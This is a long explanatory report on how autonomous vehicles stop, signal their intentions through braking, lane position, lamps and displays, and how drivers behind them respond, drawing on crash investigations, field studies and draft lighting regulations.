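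The AV usually has time to choose a better place to stop. It can pick a side street or a free stretch of kerb before it arrives, or go round the block if the space has been taken. Walking an extra 100 metres takes a passenger a little over a minute. The stop can also last longer than planned. Waymo's robotaxis can't close their own doors, so if a passenger leaves one open, somebody has to come and shut it. Waymo has paid DoorDash delivery workers to do this.

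### When standing still is not enough

On 8 November 2017, an automated shuttle in Las Vegas was carrying passengers on its first day of public service when it met a delivery truck reversing into an alley. The shuttle's sensors detected the truck at 45 metres and tracked it from then on. The shuttle began to slow at 30 metres and stopped about 3 metres away, the distance at which its software stopped for any obstacle. An attendant pressed the emergency stop button just before it halted. Eleven seconds later, the truck's right front tyre hit the shuttle's front corner at low speed. Nobody was injured.

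The truck driver had seen the shuttle turn into the street and knew that it drove itself. He later told investigators he had assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. After seeing the shuttle, he looked left, waited for a pedestrian to leave the alley, and looked right again only as he hit the shuttle.

Police cited the driver for backing into an exit-only alley. The NTSB, which does not assign fault, found that the probable cause was his reversing and his expectation that the shuttle would leave him enough room. It also found that the shuttle's attendant contributed because he was not in a position to take manual control.

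The shuttle could not leave its programmed path by itself, and the attendant needed a hand-held controller to move it or sound its horn. The controller was in a closed compartment at one end of the cabin. He and the passengers waved at the truck instead. He said he had considered switching to manual mode but had very little time, and that the mode was not meant for emergencies. Keolis, the shuttle's operator, later told attendants to take the controller out at the start of each trip and keep it within reach.

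A 3-metre margin is more suitable for a parked truck than for one that is still reversing. The shuttle had tracked the truck's movement long enough to stop further back. It might also have reversed a few metres if the street behind was clear. The truck closed the 3 metres in 11 seconds, an average speed of only about 0.6 mph, so even reversing slowly would have been fast enough.

An AV can also put itself in someone's path by stopping. In December 2025 a Waymo turning right in Palo Alto stopped inside a crossing to yield to a cyclist who was riding against a red light. The cyclist hit the car's side and went to hospital with minor injuries. In a similar crash, a Zoox stopped in a crossing for an oncoming car, and a scooter rider who had also entered against the light swerved and hit its rear corner. Either AV might have avoided the collision by stopping before the crossing or by clearing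 it.

Trials of automated shuttles offer more evidence about slow driving than about abrupt stops. People in Rochester, Minnesota, had described drivers following a shuttle aggressively and overtaking it at crossings. *Assessment of Pedestrian Safety and Driver Behavior Near an Automated Vehicle* (Morris, Craig and colleagues, 2024) compared traffic around the shuttle with traffic around ordinary vehicles and tested drivers in a simulator. It found more overtaking near the shuttle, including by drivers who passed a vehicle that had stopped at a crossing and might have been blocking their view of a pedestrian.

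Morris and colleagues inferred that the shuttle's very low speed, the queues behind it and its poor communication with other drivers could lead to more rear-end collisions, though they measured drivers' behaviour near the shuttle rather than collisions.

A queue behind a shuttle could make an abrupt stop dangerous even at low speed. For example, a shuttle travelling at 10 mph that brakes at 3 m/s² stops in 1.5 seconds. An impatient driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then brakes at 5 m/s², will hit it at nearly 7 mph. Driving closer to the speed of other traffic would shorten the queue, but the shuttle would then have to brake earlier for the same obstacle.

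### When moving on is worse

The case for stopping when uncertain is that the person ahead may have more to lose than the driver behind. Let p be the chance that a suspected danger is real and H the harm of driving into it. Let q be the chance that a hard stop causes a crash behind, and R the harm of that crash. If stopping removes the danger ahead, it does less expected harm than carrying on when

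p > qR/H

The Cruise investigation gives a very rough value for q. NHTSA analysed 7,632 hard-braking events by the cars and found that the braking had contributed to ten crashes, or about one for every 760 events. If a typical rear-end crash is a tenth as harmful as hitting a pedestrian (an invented figure), braking is worthwhile whenever the chance that a pedestrian is in the way exceeds about 1 in 7,600.

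That average covers very different situations. NHTSA selected the events by measures such as the rate of deceleration, without judging whether the braking was appropriate, and in many of them there may have been nobody close behind. With a motorcyclist half a second behind, q could be one half and the harm to the rider as great as the harm ahead. The AV should then brake hard only if the danger is more likely than not to be real. A system that ignores the road behind would brake the same way in both situations.

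For an AV that has already stopped, the speed of the road matters most. NHTSA also reviewed cases in which Cruise cars had become stuck, none of which had led to a crash or injury. It concluded that the risk depended heavily on where the car stood and whether other road users could see it. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 29 metres to stop from 25 mph, but 128 metres from 65 mph. An AV can therefore wait for advice more safely on a quiet street than on a freeway.

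Clearing the lane can be dangerous if the AV has hit someone. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco struck a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car braked hard, but she ended up underneath it. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Pulling over would have been sensible after most faults or minor collisions, but here it was much worse than blocking the street.

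Cruise paused its operations later that month and did not resume even supervised driving until May 2024. In a separate investigation, NHTSA examined whether Cruise's vehicles took enough care around pedestrians in the road. The agency closed that investigation with another recall (NHTSA, *Automated Driving System*, 2025).

A car that stays put can also hurt someone. In November 2025 a teenager in Scottsdale, Arizona, opened the door of a Waymo travelling at 35 mph and got out while it was still moving. The car braked hard but ran over his right foot at 4 mph, then stayed on it for more than eight minutes until emergency crews lifted the car. His foot was not broken. Understanding AI suggests that Waymo may have made its cars more reluctant to move after a crash because of what happened at Cruise.

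After any possible contact with a person, the AV should stay still until someone has established where that person is. The AV's own sensors may not be able to locate them. Zoox disclosed in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) that below 0.5 metres per second, about 1 mph, its vehicles might fail to detect a person lying right beside them. Passengers and bystanders can often see what the sensors miss, so remote staff need to speak to them within seconds. Remote staff also need a way to move the vehicle a few centimetres if that would free someone.

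## Showing intention through speed and position

People near an AV have to guess what it will do next, mostly from how it moves. Researchers use the term "implicit communication" for intention shown through speed, braking and position. Braking for a pedestrian slows the car and also shows that the driver intends to yield, while a wave only shows the intention. A following driver relies on movement even more, because they can seldom see the face of the driver ahead.

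Other drivers can tell little about what a stationary car will do next. In Everyday Sociology Blog's *Driving While Human* (2026), a driver describes waiting behind a Waymo that had stopped on a residential street for no clear reason. Nothing about the stop suggested which way the car would go next. It began to reverse, so the driver honked and backed up to avoid it. The Waymo stopped, then reversed again.

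### What people signal in ordinary traffic

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) reports on 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Athens and Munich. In each encounter, the pedestrian and the vehicle reached the same space at about the same time. At each site, one observer watched the pedestrian and another watched the driver.

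| Site | Encounters | Vehicle slowed for the pedestrian | Vehicle stopped for the pedestrian | Driver gestured (where recorded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds junction | 200 | 59 | 13 | 3 of 138 |
| Athens junction | 211 | 36 | 20 | 5 of 168 |
| Munich junction | 107 | 23 | 23 | 5 of 50 |
| Munich traffic island | 87 | 10 | 9 | 3 of 53 |
| Munich, away from any crossing | 25 | 0 | 0 | No data |
| Munich zebra crossing | 71 | 52 | 39 | 3 of 66 |

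No driver honked, and two flashed their headlights. Only 19 of 475 drivers and 38 of 700 pedestrians made a hand gesture. About nine in ten pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle.

The counts do not include eye contact, because a pilot showed that the observers could not reliably tell when it occurred. In a questionnaire that 144 of the pedestrians answered after crossing, about 27% said they had used eye contact to show that they meant to cross. Roughly half of the respondents in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver.

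Lee and colleagues studied sites with speed limits of around 50 km/h (31 mph) and avoided rush hour. They acknowledge that people may gesture more at lower speeds or when both sides are stuck. They also studied only pedestrians, so their results apply indirectly to drivers following a vehicle.

Felbel and colleagues (2025) studied interactions between drivers by collecting spoken diaries about lane changes on German motorways. Of the cues that drivers mentioned, 42% were movement, 45% were context (such as the spacing of traffic) and 13% were explicit signals (such as indicators), according to Lee and Domeyer's *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*.

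### How people read braking

In *Deceleration parameters as implicit communication signals for pedestrians' crossing decisions*, Tian, Tzigieras and colleagues (2023) tested how well people can tell that a car is giving way. Thirty people stood at the kerb of a simulated one-lane road while a driverless car approached at 25, 40 or 55 km/h from three or six seconds away. The car either braked at once, held its speed for a while and then braked harder, or never braked. In one task people crossed when they chose to, and in the other they watched part of the approach and judged whether the car was stopping.

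Pedestrians were better at recognising that the car was yielding when it braked early, and more of them crossed before it had stopped. When it braked late, they tended to wait until it had stopped completely.

One explanation lies in looming. One divided by the looming-based measure of urgency described earlier gives τ, roughly the number of seconds until the vehicle arrives if its speed doesn't change. For a vehicle at distance d and speed v, braking at a, τ changes at the rate

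−1 + ad/v²

A car holding its speed scores −1, and a car braking just hard enough to stop exactly where the observer is scores −0.5. A score above −0.5 means the car will stop short of the observer. In the 40 km/h trial that began 33 metres away, the early-braking car slowed at 2.0 m/s² and scored about −0.46 from the start. The late-braking car scored −1 for a second and a half, then had to brake at 4.4 m/s².

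Early braking would also have helped a driver behind. By the two-car stopping condition, a driver following one second behind and able to brake at 5 m/s² would have had 2.6 seconds to respond to the early-braking car, but only 1.2 seconds for the late-braking one.

It is less clear how hard the early braking should be. Dietrich and colleagues (2019) found that pedestrians started to cross sooner when a car braked early. Sripada, Bazilinskyy and de Winter (2021), in *Automated vehicles that communicate implicitly*, describe that braking as hard, while Tian and colleagues cite the same experiment for light braking. If pedestrians do recognize hard braking more easily, their interests conflict with those of the driver behind. Exaggerating the dip of the car's nose might make gentle braking easier to see, but Dietrich's participants disliked an artificial dip and expected the dip to match the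 braking.

### Cars with a hidden driver

Some researchers have hidden a driver in a car seat costume to see how people respond to a car that appears to have no driver. Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) did this for *Ghost Driver* on the Stanford campus, using a Volkswagen with dummy sensors and labelled as autonomous. They filmed 67 people, 49 at a crossing by a car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle, and interviewed 30 of them. Of those interviewed, 24 had noticed that the driver's seat looked empty and 26 thought the car was driving itself.

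On the first day, the hidden driver drove conservatively. On the second, the car approached faster, stopped later, and sometimes briefly moved again just as the pedestrian was about to cross. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided walking in front of it, both on the second day. Others slowed or paused when the car restarted. One pedestrian described starting to cross, seeing that the car was about to set off, and stopping to see what it would do.

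Rothenbücher and colleagues did no comparison runs with a visible driver, and people on a Silicon Valley campus may be unusually relaxed about such a car. Moore and colleagues (2019), in *The Case for Implicit External Human-Machine Interfaces for Autonomous Vehicles*, repeated the method in everyday traffic. Some pedestrians were surprised and others noticed nothing odd, but all of them crossed in front of the car without an explicit signal from it. Sripada and colleagues report that Moore's team found no significant difference in the quality of encounters with and without a visible driver.

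Other results are less reassuring. *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) describes a field study of 130 people in which Dutch pedestrians changed their behaviour around a hidden-driver vehicle, and groups reacted differently from individuals. Reactions may depend largely on whether people notice the empty seat. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024), cyclists passed the same car eight times, and a costume hid the driver in half of the encounters. Lee and Domeyer report that 30% noticed the missing driver unprompted, and 98% did once the researchers told them to look.

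The restart is the part of these studies most useful for understanding rear-end collisions. Crossings went smoothly when the car stopped and stayed put, but were disrupted when it restarted. A driver behind would have seen the same false start, but none of the studies measured what a following driver did.

### Position in the lane

A car can also show its intention by moving sideways. When Fuest and colleagues (2018) asked drivers to show pedestrians that they would not stop, most stayed in their lane but moved about half a metre away from the pedestrians. In *Using distributed simulations to investigate driver-pedestrian interactions and kinematic cues*, Yang, Lee and colleagues linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that two people could meet in the same virtual street. Their drivers moved towards pedestrians when giving way and away from them when not giving way.

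Sripada and colleagues tested sideways movement as a deliberate signal. They showed 1,104 people online 28 short videos, twice each, of a driverless car approaching at about 40 km/h. The car shifted sideways by 0.4, 0.8 or 1.2 metres, or stayed in the middle of the lane. Half of the participants saw it move towards them when it was going to stop and away when it was not, and the other half saw the reverse. All participants held down a key whenever they felt safe to cross.

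Moving towards the pedestrian worked better as a sign of yielding, and larger shifts worked better than small ones. The trend held separately for participants from Venezuela, the United States and India, though the last two groups were small. Shifts by a car that was not going to stop had little effect.

However, few people understood the signal. When the researchers asked why the car had steered left or right, about 34% gave the right answer. In an earlier pilot, only 7% did. One in ten thought the car or its driver had a problem.

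Nobody in these experiments was driving behind the car. A following driver could mistake a shift of 1.2 metres towards the kerb for parking, and the shift would open up space to overtake just as a pedestrian was about to step out. With a vehicle close behind, an AV stopping for a pedestrian should probably stay near the middle of its lane and rely on braking to show its intention.

### How much earlier the braking has to start

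To reduce its braking from a₁ to a₂ and still stop in the same place, an AV travelling at speed v has to begin earlier by

(v²/2)(1/a₂ − 1/a₁)

The table applies this to an AV at 30 mph. The last column lists the longest response time with which a driver one second behind, braking at 5 m/s², can still avoid a collision.

| AV's braking | Distance to stop | Extra distance compared with 4 m/s² | Time the follower has to respond |
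|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 22.5 m | – | 1.3 s |
| 3 m/s² | 30 m | 7.5 m | 1.9 s |
| 2 m/s² | 45 m | 22.5 m | 2.8 s |

An AV that starts braking 7.5 metres earlier can brake a quarter less hard and still stop at the same point, only about half a second later. A surprised driver behind it who takes 1.5 seconds to respond would hit the AV at about 10 mph under the harder braking, but would stay at least 5 metres away under the gentler braking. A second reduction of the same size takes twice as much extra distance. All the distances grow with the square of the speed, so at 40 mph the first reduction takes 13 metres.

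The driver behind will notice gentle braking a little later, but, as in the earlier 30 mph example, the extra time to respond more than makes up for the delay.

An AV can brake early only if it detects early that it has to stop. When the car in front causes the stop, extra following distance can help in the same way. Suppose that car brakes at 7 m/s² from 30 mph, and the AV responds in 0.3 seconds and stops 2 metres behind it. If the AV was following one second behind, it has to brake at 4.4 m/s². At two seconds behind, it needs only 2.7 m/s², and the time available to a driver one second behind the AV rises from 1.2 to 2.2 seconds.

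However, other drivers may pull into a two-second gap. The AV then has to slow to restore the gap, which can itself surprise the driver behind.

### An early case from Waymo

On 20 August 2015, a Lexus AV was being tested on Shoreline Boulevard in Mountain View, a road with three 35 mph lanes in each direction and crossings without traffic lights. It detected a pedestrian entering a crossing and began to brake. The test driver took over and braked firmly, and the car stopped before the crossing. A driver who had been changing lanes to move in behind the Lexus ran into it.

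Waymo's *Scenes from the street, December 2016* (2016) reports that when the company replayed the incident without the test driver's intervention, the software braked slightly less hard and stopped a little closer to the crossing. Waymo suggested this might have created some extra margin, but said there was no way to know whether it would have prevented the collision.

The account gives no distances or braking rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown, but it was probably small if the only difference was where the car stopped. At 35 mph, one more metre reduces braking of 4 m/s² to about 3.9, and gives the driver behind less than a tenth of a second more to react. That driver, as Waymo guessed, may have been looking to the side or rear while merging. Still, the case shows the right principle of using the room available ahead when somebody is close behind.

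### Planning for the vehicle behind

Human drivers don't reliably follow that principle. *The impact of the following vehicles' behaviors on the car-following behaviors* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses drone recordings of German motorway traffic to compare 1,024 cases in which the following car was no more than a second behind with 465 in which it was at least three seconds behind. Tailgated drivers stayed closer to the car ahead, though they drove more cautiously in other ways. An AV that copied them would give up the space it needs to brake gently.

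Some experimental controllers take the car behind into account. Liu, Zhang and colleagues review one by Wang and colleagues that learned to control a car's speed using its distance from the vehicles in front and behind and their relative speeds. Another in the review, by Zong and colleagues, used information about several vehicles ahead and one behind, and was more stable than ordinary adaptive cruise control. These controllers manage the spacing between cars in a lane, which is a simpler task than deciding how to stop for a pedestrian or abandon a turn.

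For those decisions, a planner could use the two-car stopping condition in reverse. It would measure the gap behind the AV, assume that the following driver takes 1.5 seconds to respond and brakes at 5 m/s², and calculate the hardest the AV can brake while still leaving that driver room to stop. At 30 mph, the limit is 3.6 m/s² if the driver is one second behind, which stops the AV in 25 metres, and 2.7 m/s² if the driver is half a second behind, which stops it in 33 metres. The AV should stay within the limit if it has that much room, but it has to brake harder if a person is closer.

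A planner should respond to a vehicle behind only by braking more gently when it has to brake for conditions ahead. In the three crashes that led NHTSA to investigate Cruise, the AV had braked hard in response to someone approaching fast from behind.

Small changes of speed may be too subtle to help. In a driving-simulator study of overtaking that Lee and Domeyer summarise, Mohammad and colleagues (2024) had a vehicle slow briefly as a "nudge" to show its intention. The nudges changed neither the gaps that drivers accepted nor how quickly they responded, perhaps because people could not see them in the simulator. One clear, sustained reduction in speed is therefore probably better than a series of slight ones. Once the AV has started to slow for a stop, it should keep slowing unless the reason for stopping has gone. Once it has stopped to give way, it should stay still, without edging forward,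 until it can clear the conflict.

### When slowing sends the wrong message

People may assume that a slow car is yielding. In Tian and colleagues' experiment, nearly 90% of participants at first thought that a car approaching at a constant 25 km/h from six seconds away was giving way. Even from three seconds away, about 65% thought so. An AV that slows early for its own turn could therefore lead a pedestrian to step into its path. *Social Interaction-Aware Dynamical Models and Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) cites studies in which a slow approach also made real yielding harder to understand.

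This matters less when the car is far away. Tian and colleagues found that people who crossed early did so because the gap was large, whether or not the car was braking. The risk is greatest when the AV is slow, fairly close and not going to stop. It should then slow no more than necessary and be ready for someone to step out.

Slowing early might also lead the driver behind to overtake. No experiment described here tested this for an ordinary AV, but drivers near the slow shuttle in Rochester did overtake more, including at crossings. On a road like Shoreline Boulevard, a driver who pulls out to pass a slowing AV may not see the pedestrian it is slowing for. Braking moderately over 30 metres is less likely to prompt overtaking than slowing gradually over 100 metres, so an AV should not brake as early and gently as it can.

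A gentle driving style may also have a longer-term drawback. In a simulator study that Lee and Domeyer summarise, Pan and Shi (2025) found that drivers kept longer following distances when AVs drove more aggressively. If drivers follow gentle AVs more closely, they will use up some of the margin that gentle braking creates. This is only a possibility, because the study was about overtaking on a simulated Chinese motorway.

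The same movement can mean different things in different places. In Lee and colleagues' observations, 39% of pedestrians at the Leeds junction and 38% at the Athens one crossed without stopping, compared with 3% at the Munich junction. Vehicles stopped for 21% of pedestrians at the Munich junction and 7% at the Leeds one. That share varied even more within Munich, from 55% at the zebra crossing to zero where people crossed away from any crossing. A company moving its AVs to a new city needs to check what slowing and stopping mean on different kinds of street there, as well as in the city as a whole.

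## Showing intention through lamps, displays and sound

An AV's movement can't show people nearby everything they want to know. From behind, an AV waiting for a pedestrian looks much like one that is stuck or dropping off a passenger. An external display is any lamp, screen or sound that tells people outside what the vehicle is doing. Researchers call these devices external human–machine interfaces, or eHMIs, and have studied them mostly as a way to help pedestrians in front of the vehicle.

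### Four kinds of message

An external signal can show people that the vehicle is driving itself, yielding or about to move, or why it has stopped. *Taming the eHMI jungle* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) classified 70 designs from research papers, patents and concept cars up to mid-2019. Many designs carried more than one message.

| Message | Designs with this message | What a driver behind could learn |
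|---|---|---|
| The vehicle is driving itself | 16 (23%) | It may stop where a person would not |
| It is yielding | 45 (64%) | It has a reason to stop |
| It is about to move | 20 (29%) | The queue is about to move |
| Why it has stopped | Not a separate category | Whether to wait or look for a way round |

Of the 70 designs, 64 addressed pedestrians and only ten addressed drivers of other vehicles. Twenty put a display on the windscreen and five put one on the rear. The emphasis on pedestrians has changed little since. *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles* (Tran, Dey and Tomitsch, 2026) reviewed 620 publications from 2014 to 2025 and found that 424 dealt with pedestrians and 73 with drivers.

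### Reporting an action or giving an instruction

An AV can signal that it is going to stop, for example by turning on a strip of light, or it can display an instruction to other people, such as the word "WALK" on a screen. Dey and colleagues found advice or instructions in 29% of the designs they examined, but most reviews now recommend against them.

The main reason is that an AV controls only itself. Suppose it stops for a pedestrian on a road with two lanes in each direction and shows "WALK". The AV may hide the pedestrian from a human driver approaching in the next lane. The instruction is safe only if the AV has checked that lane and correctly predicted that the other driver will stop. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026), an eye-tracking experiment in virtual reality, examines how displays interfere with crossing on multi-lane streets.

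An instruction can also reach the wrong person. A cyclist waiting beside a pedestrian could take a "WALK" message meant for the pedestrian as permission to go. Of the designs that Dey and colleagues classified, two-thirds broadcast a message to everyone in view, and only nine made it clear to a particular person that it was safe to proceed. They also ask who would be liable if someone followed the instruction and got hurt.

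*External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022), a review of the arguments for and against displays, includes two points that support using instructions: people understand "WALK" quickly and without training, and pedestrian signals already give orders. Abstract lights have to be learned, and some people have mistaken them for sensors. But words can be ambiguous too, since "GO" could describe what the car is about to do or tell the pedestrian what to do.

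The same distinction applies to displays on the rear of the AV. A display that invited the following driver to overtake would make the AV responsible for judging the oncoming traffic. An icon of a pedestrian ahead shows the driver why the AV has stopped and leaves them to decide whether to overtake.

### Experiments on crossing

In *External Human-Machine Interfaces on Automated Vehicles* (2019), De Clercq and colleagues tested four displays in virtual reality: a brake lamp on the front of the car, a smile, the word "WALK" and a moving strip of light. Their 28 participants held down a button whenever they felt safe to cross. When the car was going to stop, it began braking 35 metres away, and the display changed at 50, 35 or 20 metres.

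With every display, people felt safe sooner when the car was stopping and felt less safe when it was not. The gain was largest when the display changed at 50 metres, before the car had begun to brake. At 30 mph, those extra 15 metres give 1.1 seconds more notice. Twenty-three participants ranked no display as the worst option.

De Winter and Dodou say one of the best arguments for displays is that an AV has already planned its next action, so it can announce a stop before its movement gives any sign of one. Their review also cites a European study of 56 junction crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, in which 36 of the victims had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. Critics reply that people already cross safely by watching how cars move, and that drivers rarely gesture to them.

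In an online survey of road-crossing scenarios, 153 people crossed earlier and more confidently when vehicles had displays (Marcus, Pitts and Motamedi, 2025, *Impact of eHMI on Pedestrians' Interactions with Level-5 Automated Driving Systems*). They ranked a text display and an external speedometer as more necessary than sounds.

Results from real roads are weaker, and de Winter and Dodou summarise several of them:

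- In a busy city, pedestrians often failed to notice a light strip on the car, though most liked the idea when interviewers described it.
- In another test in real traffic, pedestrians looked at the car no more often when it had a display than when it didn't.
- Of 30 pedestrians who met an automated shuttle with a display, 17 called the display necessary, but 14 said it made no difference to how well they could understand or predict the shuttle.
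- At an airport, 102 vehicles carried a front brake lamp for three and a half months. The 197 staff surveyed reported good experiences more often than bad ones.

The airport result is the most encouraging, but the staff met the same vehicles repeatedly and had time to learn the signal. On a city street, people have many other things to look at besides the display. None of these findings concerns collisions, and Tran and colleagues count only ten papers on real deployments or on-road testing in the period they reviewed.

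### When the display is wrong

People can also come to trust a display too much. In a virtual-reality experiment that de Winter and Dodou describe, Kaleefathullah and colleagues showed pedestrians AVs with a light strip that signalled when the vehicle would stop. In the 19th encounter, the strip lit up but the AV kept going. Many participants stepped into the road, and some walked into the virtual car.

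It was reasonable to trust the strip. If a signal has been right 18 times out of 18 and an observer knows nothing else about it, a standard estimate (Laplace's rule of succession) gives a 19 in 20 chance that it will be right again. But a 5% chance that the signal is wrong is far too high for stepping in front of a moving car.

A display could mislead someone even without an electrical fault. Kaleefathullah and colleagues give the example of an AV that fails to detect one pedestrian but stops for another further down the road. Its lamp correctly signals that it is going to stop, but the first pedestrian wrongly assumes that it will stop for them. Tran and colleagues found only 14 papers on malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust, compared with 163 on light-based designs.

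### What would help the driver behind

Even experiments that include drivers tend to put them in front of the AV. *eHMI for All* (2026) covers pedestrians, cyclists and people driving a car in virtual reality. Its drivers had to turn left at a junction, and a light strip blinked when an AV was going to let them cross. A driver following the AV faces a different problem, because the AV blocks their view of whatever it is stopping for.

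Guidance from the International Organization for Standardization, which de Winter and Dodou quote, includes one message for the driver behind an AV. As the AV approaches a crossing, it could show that pedestrians are crossing ahead. This might discourage overtaking at crossings, which researchers saw near the shuttle in Rochester.

Such a message is less useful for preventing rear-end collisions. An AV can announce a planned stop, such as one for a passenger, several seconds ahead, but it could also brake gently enough for nearly any driver behind to respond safely. When it has to brake hard, it detects the danger too late for its rear display to come on before its brake lamps. In the common collision at walking pace, the driver behind is looking sideways for a gap in the traffic and would miss both the display and the lamps.

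A rear signal that the AV is about to move could make false starts worse. The driver in the earlier example gives the AV a 5% chance of stopping once it has begun to roll. If a "moving off" lamp lowers that estimate to 1%, the surprisal of a stop rises from 3.0 to 4.6, and the driver has more reason to look away. An AV should therefore not show this signal until it is committed to clearing the junction.

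No crash data yet show whether rear-facing messages reduce collisions, but a large operator could find out by showing them on a random half of its trips. Let r be the collision rate with the messages divided by the rate without them. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the half without messages needs about this many collisions:

E = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + r) / (1 − r)²

For a 30% reduction, r is 0.7 and E is about 148. At the earlier rough estimate of 2.7 front-to-rear crashes of any severity per million miles, that takes 55 million miles in each half, or 110 million in total. Waymo drove about that far in less than seven months of 2026. A 10% reduction, which seems more realistic for a small icon, would take 1.1 billion miles in total.

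**Flashing brake lamps.** Ordinary brake lamps show that a car is braking but not how hard. UN Regulation No. 48, which many countries apply, allows cars to flash their lamps during an emergency stop, but only above 50 km/h (31 mph). American rules require brake lamps to stay steadily lit. In the earlier example of hard braking from 30 mph, a flash that made a surprised driver respond a quarter of a second sooner would make the crash less severe but not prevent it. The UN rule would not allow the lamps to flash at that speed, or at the lower speeds of a queue at a junction. There is also no evidence that flashing lamps reduce collisions with AVs.

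**Vehicle-to-vehicle warnings.** A braking car can send a radio message that triggers an alert inside the cars behind, even if their drivers can't see the braking car. Lucas-Estañ and colleagues simulated emergency stops on a motorway with traffic averaging 130 km/h (81 mph). Collisions fell by half when about 55% of vehicles had the radio, when about 66% had sensors that detected the car ahead and alerted the driver, or when 45% had both.

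Radio warnings between cars help little at first because both cars need the equipment. If 20% of cars have it, the chance that any two cars both do is only 4%. If an AV company equipped its whole fleet, the chance that a car following one of its AVs could receive a warning would rise to 20%.

The simulation probably exaggerates the benefit, because Lucas-Estañ and colleagues assumed that drivers react in 0.75 seconds with an alert and 2.5 seconds without one. Green estimates that a surprised driver takes about 1.5 seconds. The benefit could still be large. In the 30 mph example, if the message took 0.1 seconds to arrive and the driver reacted 0.75 seconds later, the driver would brake 0.85 seconds after the AV and stop more than 3 metres behind it.

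But the simulated cars sent a warning only when they braked as hard as they could. An AV that stops gently from walking pace would send nothing, even though a driver looking sideways most needs an alert then. Lowering the braking threshold would set off alerts at nearly every junction, and drivers would probably learn to ignore them. For these low-speed collisions, a sensor in the following car that reacts to a shrinking gap looks more promising, and it would work behind any vehicle.

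### What AVs use now

Waymo has added signals in stages, according to Tran and colleagues. In 2020 it introduced a rooftop LED dome that shows an identifier to help passengers find their car. By 2023 the dome could also show icons for people crossing or for passengers getting in and out, and warn cyclists that a door was about to open. The cars can play a melodic sound to help passengers with low vision find them, and use audio alerts to communicate with emergency crews. In 2025 Waymo added the reversing beeps required by law.

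Of the deployed signals in the review, the icons for crossings and passengers come closest to showing the reason for a stop. They match two of the situations in which drivers have hit Waymos from behind in serious crashes. It is unclear how many following drivers notice the icons or know what they mean.

Zoox uses coloured lights and ordinary turn signals. Tran and colleagues found no publicly documented, widely deployed displays on the robotaxis of the Chinese operators Baidu and Pony.ai. WeRide uses a conventional horn, in keeping with local traffic habits. Navya and Drive.ai experimented earlier with text, symbols and emoji, but the designs that have reached the road since are mostly simpler.

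### Marker lamps and the law

A marker lamp shows only that the automated system is driving. Most proposals make it blue-green, described as cyan or turquoise, because vehicle and emergency lights already use most other colours. However, de Winter and Dodou report that people can confuse some shades of cyan with green.

Automakers in the United States have so far needed special permission to use turquoise lamps that show when an automated driving system is engaged. Mercedes-Benz obtained permits to use them with its Drive Pilot system on test vehicles in California, initially for two years, and on production cars of the 2026 model year in Nevada. Drive Pilot drives the car in set conditions but needs a human ready to take over, so police officers have reason to want to know whether it is on.

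Federal rules may soon allow the lamps nationwide. On 23 October 2026, NHTSA proposed changing its lighting standard to permit four to eight steady cyan lamps, mounted at least 15 inches above the ground, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Draft Would Allow Cyan Lamps When Occupants Aren’t Expected to Monitor* (2026). The lamps would be optional, according to Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode*.

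The draft would allow the lamps to be on only when nobody is expected to watch the road. A safety driver has to watch the road during trials, so the lamps would presumably stay off. Drivers behind a test vehicle would then see no lamps marking it as automated, even though trials produced the clearest evidence that other drivers hit AVs unusually often.

The rules elsewhere are also unfinished. Singapore requires distinctive lighting on AVs in trials, and China has drafted a national standard for marker lamps. SAE International's *Automated Driving System (ADS) Marker Lamp* (2025), a voluntary guideline first issued in 2019, covers how the lamps should perform and when they should switch on. A UN task force is still discussing a draft regulation that would apply only to vehicles fitted with the lamps. GTB's *ADS marker lamps* (2026), a working version by an international group of lighting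 experts, requires the lamps to switch on automatically with the driving system and tentatively lets countries ban them.

Drivers behind automated vehicles have received some attention in the UN discussions. In October 2025, France, Japan and others supported lamps that all road users could see from any direction, according to TF AVSR's *Automated Driving Systems Marker Lamp* (2025). A later proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS marker lamps* (2026), would prohibit the lamps from flashing. It would also let a marker lamp share a housing with a turn signal if the marker goes dark on that side while the signal blinks, so that the marker doesn't obscure the more urgent turn signal.

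Turquoise lamps are useful only if cars that can't drive themselves don't have them. In *Turquoise lamps on cars that cannot drive themselves*, Smith describes finding turquoise lights in a Chinese shopping mall on several manufacturers' cars, all of which had only driver assistance. If such lights spread, a police officer who sees someone asleep at the wheel of a car with turquoise lamps won't know whether that person should be driving.

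### Should AVs carry a label?

A label could help by correcting a following driver's expectations. A driver who knows that the car ahead drives itself, and that such cars sometimes stop again after setting off, may leave more room or wait for it to clear the junction. A driver who expects a hard stop also needs a much shorter time gap than one who is surprised, as in the earlier 30 mph example. But a lamp that stays lit throughout the trip can't signal when a stop is coming, and few people will stay that alert behind every AV where AVs are common.

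A survey that China submitted to the UN task force in November 2026 suggests how people might react. Of its 4,865 respondents, 84% supported marker lamps, and they prioritized visibility from the rear, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Among drivers, 64% agreed they would change lanes to avoid an AV. Among cyclists, 78% agreed they would slow down, and 72% of pedestrians reported hesitating.

These are answers to a questionnaire, and actual behaviour may differ. If drivers did behave this way, fewer of them would be directly behind an AV when it stopped. But each lane change carries some risk, and a driver who moves out at the last moment leaves the stopped AV directly ahead of the next driver, as happened with the stranded robotaxi in Wuhan. Pedestrians who hesitate in front of an AV could also prolong its stops.

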